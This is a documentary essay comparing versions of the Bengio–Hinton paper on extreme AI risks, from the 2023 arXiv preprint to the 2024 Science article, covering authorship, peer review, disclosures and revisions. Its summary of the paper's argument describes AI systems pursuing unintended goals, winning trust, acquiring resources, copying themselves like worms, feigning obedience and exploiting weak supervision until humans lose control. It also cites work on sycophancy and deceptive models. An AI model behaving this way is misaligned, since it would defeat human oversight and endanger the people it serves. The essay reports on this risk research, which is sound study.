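# From arXiv preprint to Science: how "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" became a journal article

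## The paper and its two forms

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 22 colleagues, is a short paper on the most serious risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and what companies and governments should do about them. It was posted online on 24 October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. On 20 May 2024, the journal *Science* published a rewritten version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues. It appeared as a Policy Forum, the journal's format for short articles that discuss the policy implications of science and may argue for an opinion.

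### The authors

Three of the authors, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, hold the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Bengio and Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, and Yao is a theorist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, signed the October 2023 text and died two months before the *Science* article came out. The University of Oxford's press release for the article, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), used the plural "Nobel laureates", but Kahneman was the only one on the list in May 2024. Hinton won the physics prize that October.

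The other authors come from several fields. Stuart Russell wrote a standard textbook on AI, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz wrote one on the theory of machine learning. Gillian Hadfield, Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao work on law and public policy, and Yuval Noah Harari is a historian with a very large popular readership. According to the affiliations on the October title page, seven of the 24 worked in Canada, five at American universities, four in Britain, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. The remaining author, Ashwin Acharya, listed a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The *Science* version added a twenty-fifth author, the computer-vision researcher Trevor Darrell.

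Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, are last in the author list, and a footnote in the October file marks them as equal contributors. Oxford also named them as the interview contacts, which suggests that they ran the project day to day.

The authors' identities matter more here than they would for a technical paper. The authors collect other people's findings and draw a judgment from them, with no experiment or theorem of their own, so readers have to decide how far to trust that judgment.

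### The argument

The case has six steps. The details below come from the October text.

1. AI is improving quickly and need not stop at the human level. In 2019 GPT-2, an early language model from the company OpenAI, could not reliably count to ten. Four years later such systems could write software and advise people on intellectual topics. Technology companies had the cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. The authors conclude that people should take seriously the possibility of general-purpose systems that outperform humans in many critical domains "within this decade or the next".

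2. Companies are working on autonomous systems, meaning systems that plan, act in the world and pursue goals. OpenAI's GPT-4 was not autonomous, yet developers soon adapted it to browse the web, to design and carry out chemistry experiments and to operate other software.

3. Such systems may pursue goals that their developers never intended. A malicious person could build in a harmful goal on purpose. A well-meaning developer could do it by accident, because no one knows how to align an AI system's behaviour reliably with complex values, and a developer in a race has a motive to skimp on testing.

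4. People may then lose control and fail to get it back. A system with a harmful goal could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself from server to server as computer worms do. Control could also slip away without any struggle: companies, governments and armies that fear being outcompeted hand decisions to faster, cheaper systems and cut back on human checking. At the far end the authors put the extinction of humanity.

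5. Safety research is behind. More capable systems are better at exploiting weak supervision. They behave unpredictably in new situations, researchers cannot yet explain their inner workings, and some capabilities come to light only during training or well after release. In its press release the University of Oxford put the share of AI publications that concern safety at an estimated 1 to 3 percent.

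6. Institutions are weak. Governments have working regimes for medicines, finance and nuclear energy and had nothing comparable for AI. Without rules, companies may take the gains and leave society with the damage, much as a factory saves money by dumping its waste in a river.

The abstract in *Science* covers nearly the same topics in seven sentences, from rapid progress through autonomous systems and loss of control to lagging research and inadequate governance.

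These steps have different kinds of support. Anyone could check the fifth and sixth against research budgets and laws in 2023. The first is a cautious forecast. The authors ask readers to take a possibility seriously but give no date or probability. The third and fourth are the most disputed because they use the faults of existing systems to predict the behavior of much stronger ones. The authors are fairly candid that some of the failures they fear, such as a system learning to feign obedience, had been "so far seen only in theoretical models".

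Some of the recommendations depend on those two steps more than others. The authors also warn of large-scale crime, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance, which require only capable systems and people willing to misuse them. A reader who doubts that an AI system would ever escape human control can therefore still accept the case for incident reporting or for testing before release. The case for licences and pauses is harder for that reader to accept, because the authors reserve these measures for exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that could circumvent human control.

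They also anticipate the objection that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the misinformation and discrimination that algorithms already cause. They reply that present and future harms often share mechanisms and remedies, so money spent on governance and safety helps with both. That is plausible for general measures such as incident reporting, but less obviously true of a research budget, where a grant for one problem leaves less money for others.

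### What the authors ask for

In October 2023 Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They also asked the leading AI developers to promptly publish if-then commitments, in which a company states in advance what safety measure it will take if its system shows a specified dangerous capability. They wanted outsiders to scrutinise these commitments, and intended them to serve until regulation arrived.

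Most of the paper's remaining demands are for governments. Regulators should protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and require developers to register their models and report incidents. They should also get access to advanced systems before release to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system can do something hazardous, such as break into computers or help make a pandemic pathogen widely accessible. Safety standards should become stricter as capabilities grow. Developers and owners of frontier AI, the few most capable general-purpose systems of the day, should be legally liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. For the strongest future systems, governments should be ready to license development, pause it, and require security that would withstand state-level hackers. They should avoid imposing undue bureaucracy on small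 and predictable models.

The requests in *Science* are similar. As the University of Oxford summarised them, governments should set up fast-acting expert institutions with far more money than current plans allowed. The press release compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Governments should also make rigorous risk assessment compulsory and adopt rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Developers should have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. As in aviation, the developer would have to show that the system is safe, rather than a regulator having to show that it is dangerous.

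### Preprints, peer review and versions

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, journal review. Many researchers post theirs on arXiv, a free online repository. Its moderators screen submissions for subject and basic scholarly form but do not peer-review them.

Authors can replace a paper on arXiv as often as they like. Each replacement contains the full text and becomes a new numbered version (v2, v3 and so on) once it is public, according to the repository's help page *Submission Version Availability*. Earlier versions stay open to everyone, according to a companion page, *To replace an article*, while corrections made before the daily deadline on the day of submission don't produce a new number. The public record therefore contains the finished versions, but not the drafts in between or who asked for a change. A link without a version number opens the newest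 version, so a reader who follows a citation from 2023 may find the 2024 text, which has a different title.

In peer review, a journal's editors choose outside experts to assess a manuscript before publication. The experts report to the editors, who decide whether to accept the manuscript, reject it or send it back for changes. Editors also ask for their own changes to length, tone or structure, and these can reshape a text as much as the reviewers' changes do.

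The catalogues of Oxford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem both label the *Science* article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, as peer-reviewed. Such entries are weak evidence of peer review because they can contain errors, and Oxford's almost certainly does. It gives the acceptance date as 9 September 2023, more than six weeks before the authors released their first version in October. That version cites web pages they consulted on 15 September and 16 October, so they were still working on it after *Science* had supposedly accepted the later article.

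Publishers and libraries have a vocabulary for the stages of an article, which the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body, published in *Journal Article Versions (JAV)* (2008). Three of its seven stages matter here. An Author's Original is the text its author considers good enough to release for review. NISO's working group preferred "original" to "draft" because "draft" suggests incompleteness, and it warned that "preprint" is not an exact synonym for either word. An Accepted Manuscript is the version a journal has agreed to publish. The Version of Record is the published article.

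The October text was an Author's Original, and the article in *Science* is the Version of Record. On 22 May 2024, two days after publication, the authors posted another version on arXiv with the publisher's permission. This version is closest to an Accepted Manuscript. It has the substance of the published article but not the journal's layout, and its wording can differ where authors or editors made late changes to only one text. Quotations from it are therefore good evidence of the published article's argument but weaker evidence of its exact wording.

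One day after that posting, NISO (2024) opened a draft revision of its vocabulary for public comment. It explained that the growth of preprints had made the idea of a single version of record "less relevant". The paper on AI risks is a fair example, since it had four public texts in seven months.

| Text | Date | Title | Authors | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October version | 24 October 2023 (web); 26 October (arXiv v1) | Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress | 24 | 59 |
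| November version | 12 November 2023 (arXiv v2) | Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| *Science* text | 20 May 2024 (online); 24 May (issue) | Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress | 25 | unconfirmed |
| Author's version | 22 May 2024 (arXiv v3) | Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress | 25 | unconfirmed |

The October version is seven pages long, and references take up nearly half of it. Of the 59 references, 23 have arXiv numbers, meaning they were available as preprints. The *Science* version is four pages long (volume 384, pages 842–845).

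### What a comparison can show

This policy argument is unusual because largely the same people made largely the same case twice, first on their own and then through a journal, and the earlier texts are still available to compare with the later ones. Publishing in a journal may explain any differences in wording, evidence or demands.

A new sentence in the *Science* version could come from a reviewer's objection, an editor's word limit, an author's second thoughts or an event in the news, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the sentence alone. Governments and companies acted on AI between October 2023 and May 2024, and the authors had time to read criticism and reconsider. Dates sometimes help. A change already present in the November version was made less than three weeks after the first release, when the authors had fresh public reactions to draw on, so it cannot have come from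 the final editing in spring 2024. A change that first appears in May 2024 could have any of the four causes, unless other evidence, such as a journal rule or an author's statement, narrows them down.

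## The preprint of October 2023 and its first revision

### The release

The October version went up on a website on 24 October 2023, with links to a PDF and a separate policy supplement. Bengio and colleagues seem to have finished in a hurry. They had put only "Forthcoming" in the space for an arXiv link, and their suggested citation had a placeholder instead of an arXiv number and misspelt Daniel Kahneman's surname. The paper reached arXiv two days later.

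The likely reason for the hurry was the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, 28 countries sent representatives. In the resulting Bletchley Declaration, they agreed to support scientific research on AI safety. A paper released eight days before the summit could still reach the delegates and the journalists covering it. Stuart Russell told TIME that governments had accepted that the risks were real and were asking the AI community what to do, and that the paper was an answer.

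At least three versions of the PDF circulated. One six-page copy has no abstract and misspells two authors' names, Kahneman and Sheila McIlraith. Bengio and colleagues misspelled Kahneman's name the same way on the website, so this copy is probably the earliest. Another six-page copy has an abstract that describes the text as a "short commentary". The seven-page arXiv file has a third opening, which includes the words "short consensus paper". Apart from layout and punctuation, the argument and recommendations are the same in all three, so any of them can be compared with the November text.

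### The policy supplement

Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that the experts released the paper and the supplement together. The arXiv file does not include the supplement, so it is not part of the numbered version history. Quotations from the week of the release show part of the supplement's content.

The longest quotation comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, in its notice of the paper by Bengio and colleagues. The passage reads like a briefing for officials, describing the authors in the third person as experts "from the US, China, EU, UK, and other countries". It names the EU, which has a single author, but not Canada, which has more than any other country, because whoever drafted it was thinking of the governments that had to act.

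The list of risks also differs a little. The supplement includes rapid job displacement, which "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" does not name as a risk, though it does predict that AI systems will become cheaper than human workers. The supplement is milder on loss of control, which it calls "a genuine concern", while the paper warns of an irreversible loss that could end in human extinction.

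Two quotations in the press may also come from the supplement. Mukherjee (2023), in the Reuters report *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, quoted a demand that governments "mandate that companies are legally liable for harms". "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" instead calls for regulators to hold developers and owners "legally accountable". TIME put quotation marks around "exceptionally capable future models", where the paper has "exceptionally capable future AI systems". Two such mismatches on the same day suggest that reporters had a second text with the same demands in slightly different words, although journalists do misquote. This complicates any comparison of versions, because a phrase that looks new in November may already have been in the supplement.

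### The press coverage

Several outlets mistook the paper for another open letter. Mukherjee called it a letter, and so did The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023), which remarked that open letters about AI were piling up. TIME made the same mistake and corrected it the same day, but the corrected article still describes Russell as a co-author of "the letter".

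The mistake is understandable, because by TIME's count this was the year's third prominent statement by AI experts. In March, tens of thousands of people had signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, more than 500 academics and industry leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed both. The October paper had similarly famous names at the top, but it also had scholarly references and a long list of measures.

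Reporters mostly focused on the demand for a third of AI research budgets. Mukherjee opened with it, and VentureBeat, a technology news site, also gave it prominence. VentureBeat considered the proposals significant because the summit was a week away. The power to stop development got less attention, though it was mentioned in The Guardian's *Reckless use of AI will put society and lives at risk* (27 October 2023). In that article, Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the preprint, added that companies would build models many times more powerful over the next 18 months.

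TIME's reporter judged that the recommendations "do not break new ground", since they closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts, probably the one by Schuett and colleagues that the paper cites. If that judgment is right, the main news was who was making the recommendations. A co-author took a similar view in a comment under a copy of the paper on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong. He was apparently Jan Brauner, since another reader identified the user "JanB" as an author. He liked that leading academics from China and the West had written the paper together, "with no participation from industry". He also called it the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do, apart from pausing AI.

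The remark about industry is too strong. TIME identified Pieter Abbeel as co-founder, president and chief scientist of Covariant.ai, a robotics company. The paper's title page lists only his post at Berkeley. Russell's own description, "reasonably free of influence from vested interests", is easier to defend, because none of the authors listed an affiliation with any company then building the largest general-purpose models.

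Abbeel had not signed the earlier open letters, and he told TIME that this paper's cautiously optimistic tone suited him better than the letters' alarm. The authors had therefore brought in someone the earlier wording had kept away. They also had a practical reason to be careful with later changes, since a harsher text might not have suited all of them.

### The first objections

TIME reported that some AI developers and commentators warned that licensing would favour large companies, which can bear the regulatory burden more easily. Bengio called this a "completely false argument", because the burden would fall only on companies that develop the largest and most capable models. He was more worried about another form of regulatory capture, in which companies weaken legislation until it is ineffective. Russell called the idea that large firms were cynically seeking regulation to shut out small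 ones "utter nonsense on stilts". He said that sandwich shops face more rules than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of new cafes and restaurants open every year.

Bengio's reply is the better of the two, and it fits the October text, which reserves licences for the strongest future systems. But it works only as long as the threshold stays above what smaller firms can build. If training becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more of these firms over time, and a newcomer who wants to compete at the frontier needs the licence from the start. Russell's comparison doesn't help much with that, because a cafe can meet hygiene rules at a modest cost, while in 2023 nobody knew what a licence for a frontier model would require.

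One reader on the forum thought it unwise for people in AI safety to try to deny governments and armies the technology of AI-powered manipulation. He argued that states regard it as important to modern warfare and would retaliate, so the safety community should protect itself against manipulation instead. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the paper, which lists mass manipulation among the risks but never proposes taking the technology away from armies. The comment does touch on a real omission, because the recommendations treat governments almost entirely as regulators and barely address governments that misuse AI themselves.

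Another reader welcomed the Chinese co-authors. He was tired of the argument that regulation in the West would only let China catch up, and he hoped that the paper would prompt the Chinese government to question its own researchers about the risks. TIME's survey of the law gave him some support, because China's rules for chatbots had been in force since August, while the EU's AI Act had not yet passed and the United States had only voluntary commitments from 15 developers.

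### The changes of 12 November

The authors replaced the arXiv text on 12 November, 19 days after the release, but kept the title. The substantial changes are in the recommendations.

| Passage | October version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Research list | Oversight and honesty, robustness, interpretability, risk evaluations, emerging challenges | Adds "Inclusive AI development" |
| Duties of companies | Register models, report incidents, accept liability, publish if-then commitments | Adds a duty to show that their plans keep risks acceptable |
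| AI autonomy in key social roles | A danger in the analysis, with no specific measure against it | Adds limits on such autonomy |
| Response to worrying capabilities | "pause development" | "halt their development and deployment" |
| Governance heading | "Urgent governance measures" | Drops "Urgent" |
| References | 59 | 65 |

The PDF files are the safer source for repeating the comparison, because at least one stored copy of arXiv's abstract page for v1 shows a later abstract. Anyone relying on that copy would date the abstract too early.

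Bengio and colleagues number their sources in order of first citation, so the reference list helps locate the changes. One new entry is a chapter by the economist Amartya Sen on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. It comes between the source for interpretability and the source for risk evaluations. The new item on inclusive development therefore probably appears there too, and the choice of Sen suggests that it concerns whose values should count when AI affects many people. All five October items were about whether people can understand, test and control a system. Bengio and colleagues had asked for "safe and ethical objectives" and funding for "ethical use", but had listed no research problem that was mainly ethical.

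The new duty on companies shifts some of the work away from the regulator. The October version gave regulators the job of testing systems before release and asked companies for if-then commitments. A company could keep all of those commitments without arguing that the overall risk was acceptable. The November version requires that argument, an idea that later developed into the demand for safety cases. The last of the new references is a 2023 international standard on managing AI risk. Its position in the reference list shows that it was first cited late in the governance section, where it would suit this new duty.

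The limits on autonomy fill a gap in the October text. It had warned that people might simply hand control to AI systems, but licences, access controls and protection against hackers do little to stop people from giving up decisions willingly. Limiting what AI systems may decide in key social roles addresses the problem directly.

The change from "pause" to "halt" makes little difference, because in the October version the pause was already meant to last "until adequate protections are ready", rather than for a fixed period like the six months in the March letter. The addition of "deployment" matters more. If a dangerous capability is discovered after training, stopping development alone may be too late, since the company already has the system and can sell it. Under the new wording, governments should also be able to keep such a system off the market, or stop its use if it is already there.

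The new heading does not change any of the paper's demands. In the October version, the first sentence under the heading also began "We urgently need", so it repeated the heading's point.

### Why the authors revised the text

The revision was public by the middle of November, six months before the article in *Science*. It added a duty on companies, limits on autonomy and a power to halt deployment. A reader who compares only the October text with the published article may well credit all of these changes to the journal's reviewers or editors. An early comment from the journal could in principle have played a part, but 19 days left very little time for submission, review and rewriting.

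The authors added a paper by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. That paper dates from October 2023, so they were probably just updating their evidence. But Sen's chapter is from 1986 and the risk-management standard from February 2023. The authors could have cited both in the first version, and something led them to decide later that they needed them.

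Readers' comments may have influenced the revision, but the objections on record explain almost none of the changes. The critics of licensing wanted lighter rules, and Bengio and Russell rejected their argument outright. In November the authors called for more government powers. The additions also don't answer the complaint about manipulation technology. Private comments from colleagues could have mattered more, as could discussions among the 24 authors.

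The summit had ended ten days before the revision. Its participants wanted the benefits of AI to be used "for good and for all", as quoted by the Centre for Future Generations, and the new item on inclusive development sounds similar. This is weak evidence that the summit influenced the revision, because such language is common in international declarations. An agreement to support safety research also doesn't obviously explain why the revision asks for a stronger power to stop deployment.

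Preparation for a journal explains the calmer heading and the extra references better than it explains the tougher demands. This explanation is also hard to test without a reliable submission date. The simplest explanation for the limits on autonomy, the research item and the duty on companies is that the authors reread their own text. Each addition fills a gap that a careful reader could find in the October version without any outside event.

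The word "halt" may predate the November version. On 27 October The Guardian reported that the experts wanted governments to be able to "halt development" of exceptionally powerful models, and it called its source a "policy document". The reporter may have been paraphrasing "pause". If "halt" came from the supplement, the authors had used both words since the day of the release, and the November revision only made the paper consistent with the supplement.

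## How Science reviewed and edited the paper

### The route through the journal

A Policy Forum is commentary, which *Science* has handled more flexibly than research papers. Its publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), allows contributors to argue for a position in these articles. *Engaging policy in science writing*, a study of 220 Policy Forums by Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts, quotes the AAAS instruction that "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged".

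*Science*'s editors read each submitted manuscript and can reject it without consulting anyone else. If they are interested, they may send it to outside experts, but they have not always had to do so for commentary. In the online discussion *Are comments considered publications*, one user quoted an older page of the journal's instructions: "Commentary material may be peer-reviewed at the Editors' discretion." Ruhl and colleagues write that Policy Forums get outside review "in many cases", so an article's appearance in that section does not prove that outside experts reviewed it.

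There is better evidence for the paper on AI risks. On 21 May 2024, the day after publication, a user called Akash posted extracts from the paper on the forum LessWrong under the heading *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress [Linkpost]*. In the comments, someone who seemed to know the manuscript's history mentioned a version "after peer-review (before editorial comments)". If that is right, outside experts reviewed the paper before the editors commented on it. The remark is informal, but it came up in an argument about something else, so the commenter had little reason to invent a review.

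After the outside review, authors revise their text and editors fit it to the journal's format. According to *Science formatting requirements*, a commercial guide for authors from Manusights, the limits for a Policy Forum are 2,000 to 3,000 words, 15 references and one or two figures. The guide is second-hand, but the numbered references in the extracts that Akash posted stop at 15, which is consistent with its limit. For much of the other evidence, the authors direct readers to the supplementary materials, a separate online file, with the note "see SM".

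These limits would have constrained the paper's references much more than its text. The November version had just under 2,000 words before its reference list, so the authors had room to add material. But it had 65 references, and at least 50 would have had to be left out of the printed list. The author's version on arXiv, where no such limit applies, has 95 references.

Moving the references makes the evidence harder to check in a paper that rests on other people's findings. A reader of the November version who doubted that computer worms can spread undetected could find a numbered source at the end of the same file, while a reader of the *Science* text has to open the supplement. The author's version is therefore more convenient for checking the evidence, though it is a weaker guide to the exact published wording.

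Some small differences between the November version and the extracts look like a copy editor's work and don't affect the argument. "Compared to humans" became "Compared with humans", "domains like" became "domains such as", and the word after a colon was capitalized.

The authors had already posted their argument on arXiv in October. AAAS, which publishes *Science*, allows authors to post a submitted manuscript there, but warns that this may count as prior publication and tells them to check with the editor, according to the *Default Policy* entry in Sherpa Romeo, a database of publishers' sharing rules. *Science* still published the paper, so it cannot have treated the October release as disqualifying, despite all the press coverage. The rule may have given the journal a reason to want a visibly different article, though that is only a guess.

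The rules for accepted manuscripts are tighter. Sherpa Romeo lists an author's own homepage and a university repository as permitted locations once the article is out, and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, after six months. It lists arXiv only for submitted manuscripts, which would explain why the authors needed the publisher's permission to post their version there two days after publication. According to Oxford's catalogue entry for *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the authors own the copyright, but AAAS holds an exclusive licence to the article.

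Journals may also put a forthcoming article under a press embargo. The Council of Science Editors, in *2.6 Responsibilities to the Media*, defines an embargo as an agreement or request that reporters given early access hold their stories until a set time. It considers a week ample for preparing coverage. An embargo lets the journal control when the news comes out, whereas in October the authors had chosen the date themselves. *Science* put the article online on Monday 20 May, four days before the date of the printed issue and one day before the second international AI summit opened in Seoul.

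### When the steps took place

Oxford's catalogue gives the acceptance date as 9 September 2023. The October version makes that date very doubtful, and the reference list of the author's version all but rules it out. The list includes the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a January 2024 experiment on language models trained to deceive, and two papers from April 2024. If the date were right, Bengio and colleagues would have had to rework their sources for eight months after acceptance, which goes well beyond the late reference that authors can sometimes add. Oxford received the manuscript file on 7 June 2024, and whoever filled in the entry probably typed the wrong date.

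The reference list also gives better clues to the real timetable, because it includes access dates for many of the web pages cited.

| Date | What happened | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2023 | The authors posted the revised preprint | Before submission, or soon after it |
| 12 February 2024 | They consulted four web pages, one of them on safety cases | Preparing the submission, or revising after review |
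| By 27 March 2024 | Kahneman approved the reviewed manuscript before his death | Review and main revision finished |
| April 2024 | Two of the papers they cite came out | Editing |
| 1 May 2024 | They consulted the 2023 statement on extinction risk | Late editing |
| 20 May 2024 | *Science* published the article online | Publication |

The access dates are not fully reliable. The November version lists 16 October 2023 as the access date for OpenAI's page on ChatGPT plugins, but the author's version lists 15 September, the same date as for several other entries. The entry for the EU's AI Act has "NA" in place of the month and day. Someone seems to have filled in the older dates in bulk, and the four dates of 12 February may also come from one session of work on the list, which is still good enough for dating the manuscript.

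One affiliation note in the author's version refers to the time of the paper's first submission, so the authors must have submitted it at least twice, most likely once before review and once after. If they were still preparing the first submission on 12 February, then the review, the revision and the round of approval all took place within 44 days. That would be possible but quick for a paper with 25 authors. It seems more likely that they submitted during the winter and were already revising in February.

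The article's digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code for a publication, ends in adn0117, which is apparently the journal's manuscript number. *Science* prints submission dates on its research papers, so the dates on papers with neighbouring numbers could indicate when this article was submitted.

The four pages consulted in February also help to date the content. They were British Ministry of Defence guidance on safety cases, China's rules for generative AI, a British government paper on regulation, and an online almanac of AI safety research. The authors were therefore working on safety cases and existing regulation about six weeks before Kahneman died. The editors' later comments probably didn't prompt either topic, although a reviewer could have suggested them.

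The papers from the spring of 2024 are less precise evidence of the text's date than they first appear, because members of the group helped write at least four of them. Anca Dragan co-wrote a March paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, and David Krueger co-wrote one on safety cases the same month. Gillian Hadfield worked on an April paper about reporting requirements for AI developers. Bengio, Hadfield and Russell helped write an article on regulating artificial agents, which *Science* published that April. All five researchers could have drawn on the text before it was public and completed the citations later.

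The date of 1 May, 19 days before publication, belongs to the first entry in the reference list, the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. The November version's list began with a different source, a paper on the unexpected abilities of large language models. The authors number their sources in order of citation, so someone was adding or checking a source for the beginning of the text on that date.

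### Who approved the final wording

Kahneman died on 27 March 2024, while the paper was still at the journal. In the discussion under Akash's post, one reader was uneasy about seeing his name on the paper. This reader argued that, by the standards of scientific publishing, a co-author has to be alive and able to consent to the final version. Nobody could ask Kahneman about edits made after his death, so the article might contain statements he would not have endorsed.

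The person who had mentioned the peer review replied that Kahneman had died only shortly before the paper was finished. According to the reply, he had approved the manuscript after the outside review but before the editors' comments, and had therefore approved "all substantial content". The writer was probably one of the authors, because the reply is written from the point of view of someone involved in the decision and only an insider would know which draft Kahneman had seen.

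JanB (2024), apparently the co-author Jan Brauner, announced the article separately in *Paper in Science*, posted on 23 May on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. A further comment under that post said that "we" had looked into academic norms and concluded that including Kahneman was probably the standard choice. The commenter added that this was especially clear because, "if I remember right", the other authors had not had another round of approval for the final edits either. The commenter was speaking for the people who had settled the author list, and was most likely JanB.

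This is quite a good defence of Kahneman's inclusion, because it means the organisers treated him like everyone else. But it also means a reader can infer less from the other 24 names. If the recollection is right, the authors as a group last approved the paper before the final edits, and a smaller group dealt with the editors. The comparison with Kahneman isn't exact, because a living co-author could still ask to see the proofs, object to a sentence or disown it in public afterwards.

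How much this matters depends on what changed after the approval. The manuscript that Kahneman saw is not one of the four public texts, so outsiders have to rely on the assurance about "all substantial content", which came from someone with a stake in the answer. The only late changes that can be dated are a couple of April citations and a source for the opening, which are compatible with light editing. But an editor who cuts a qualifying clause to save space, without adding any content, might still affect whether an author would be willing to sign the paper.

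Another reader guessed that Kahneman had not been a major contributor and that his name mainly signalled endorsement. This reader thought that someone who did serious work on a paper and then died should probably stay on the author list, with a footnote saying that they died during the writing and might not endorse everything in the final version. The author's version includes part of such a note. Bengio and colleagues thank Kahneman in a tribute for his "remarkable contributions to this paper", but they don't say which draft he approved. A sentence on that would have answered most of the objection. The praise doesn't settle how much he contributed, since tributes to the dead are usually generous.

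One participant trusted *Science* to have handled the matter well because a mistake would have embarrassed the journal. That is a fair reason to think the editors knew a co-author had died and agreed to keep his name, but it doesn't show which wording he had read.

JanB's announcement names 24 authors but leaves out Trevor Darrell, who had joined since the October version. JanB probably copied the older list.

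Readers can reasonably treat the main claims and recommendations as the group's agreed position. A single adjective or qualification is weaker evidence of what the group thought, especially if it first appears in May 2024, because the few people who finished the text may have chosen it on their own.

### What the authors disclosed

Neither the October nor the November version has a statement of competing interests. The author's version includes one in its acknowledgments. It lists a board seat that Krueger took up in 2024, so the authors must have written or updated the statement during the journal process. Journals routinely require these statements, so the authors probably added it for *Science*.

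The most relevant entry is Hadfield's. She was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, from 2018 to 2023. In October 2023, JanB had praised the paper for having no industry participation, but Hadfield had advised OpenAI until some point that year. She also belonged to a technology advisory group at RAND, an American research organisation, and to a steering committee at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and other organisations together.

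Her role at OpenAI does not show that the company influenced the text. The paper recommends registration, liability and outside testing, all of which would have cost OpenAI money and limited its freedom. Critics who believe licensing protects large companies from new competitors might read the connection differently, but in October they could not have learned of it from the paper itself.

Krueger's entry shows that in 2023 he served as a research director for Britain's Foundation Model Task Force, a government team working on the safety of advanced AI. The British government also hosted the Bletchley summit. In 2024 Krueger joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit organisation. Both positions are useful to know about when he recommends that governments build up their expertise, though neither is surprising for someone who wants stronger regulation.

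Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Pieter Abbeel both had money or careers tied to AI businesses. Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Abbeel was an investment partner at AIX Ventures, an AI start-up fund, and also had a role at the robotics company that TIME had already mentioned. The strictest proposals are aimed at a few frontier developers, so they would not obviously have helped or hurt these firms.

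None of the entries in the statement is a strong reason to dismiss the argument. Still, "no participation from industry" was a poor description of the group, and readers of the preprints had little way to know that.

### How to assign a cause to a change

Given the dates and the testimony, a change between versions counts as the work of reviewers or editors only if a participant's statement or a document supports that. Every other change is labeled as already in the November version, prompted by a datable event, or of unknown origin.

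| Label | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers or editors | Testimony, or a document such as a journal rule | Only 15 numbered references, with other sources in a supplement |
| Already in November | The same idea or wording in arXiv v2 | The power to halt development and deployment |
| Datable event | A direct link to something that happened after the earlier text | A citation of the EU AI Act's text of January 2024 |
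| Unknown origin | None of the above | "We do not know for certain how the future of AI will unfold" |

The November version is the most useful one for checking what the journal changed. In *Science*, the authors want governments to be ready to license the strongest systems, restrict their autonomy, halt their development and deployment, control access to them and require strong security. The November version has the same sentence with one more comma. Some of these powers are missing from the October version, so someone who compared only that version with *Science* might suspect that a reviewer had asked for them.

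The last example in the table, the sentence about the uncertain future, shows why the rule has to be strict. The sentence is not in the November version and fits the journal's instruction to acknowledge other views, so an editor may have prompted it. But Bengio and colleagues had already expressed similar uncertainty in November, when they wrote of missing AI capabilities that "we do not know how long it will take to develop them". They may have expanded that point themselves, or a reviewer may have asked them to.

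Later events can explain why a change became possible, but they do not show who suggested it. The 2023 preprint could not have cited a text from January 2024, for example, but the idea of adding that citation may still have come from a reviewer who found the section on regulation out of date.

If the testimony about Kahneman is right and he had approved all the substantial content, the large additions were in the manuscript before the editors made their final comments. They would have come from the authors, the outside reviewers or an earlier request by the editors. Without the reviewers' reports or the authors' replies, nobody outside the process can tell which.

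## What changed in the account of AI progress and risk

In November 2023 the authors mainly changed their recommendations and left the passages on progress and risk much as they were in October. By May 2024 they had rewritten almost all of those passages too. The table pairs the November wording with the *Science* text and labels each change using the rule for assigning causes.

| Topic | November version | *Science* text | Label |
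|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "In 2019, GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten" | "Present deep-learning systems still lack important capabilities" | New first sentence already in November, further down; the move is of unknown origin |
| Pace of progress | "The rate of improvement is already staggering" | Yearly growth rates for investment, chips and algorithms | Unknown origin |
| Uncertainty | No equivalent sentence | "We do not know for certain how the future of AI will unfold" | Unknown origin |
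| Misalignment | "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior with complex values" | The reward signal "usually fails to fully capture the intended objectives" | Unknown origin |
| Control | "will pose unprecedented control challenges" | "may soon pose unprecedented control challenges" | Unknown origin |
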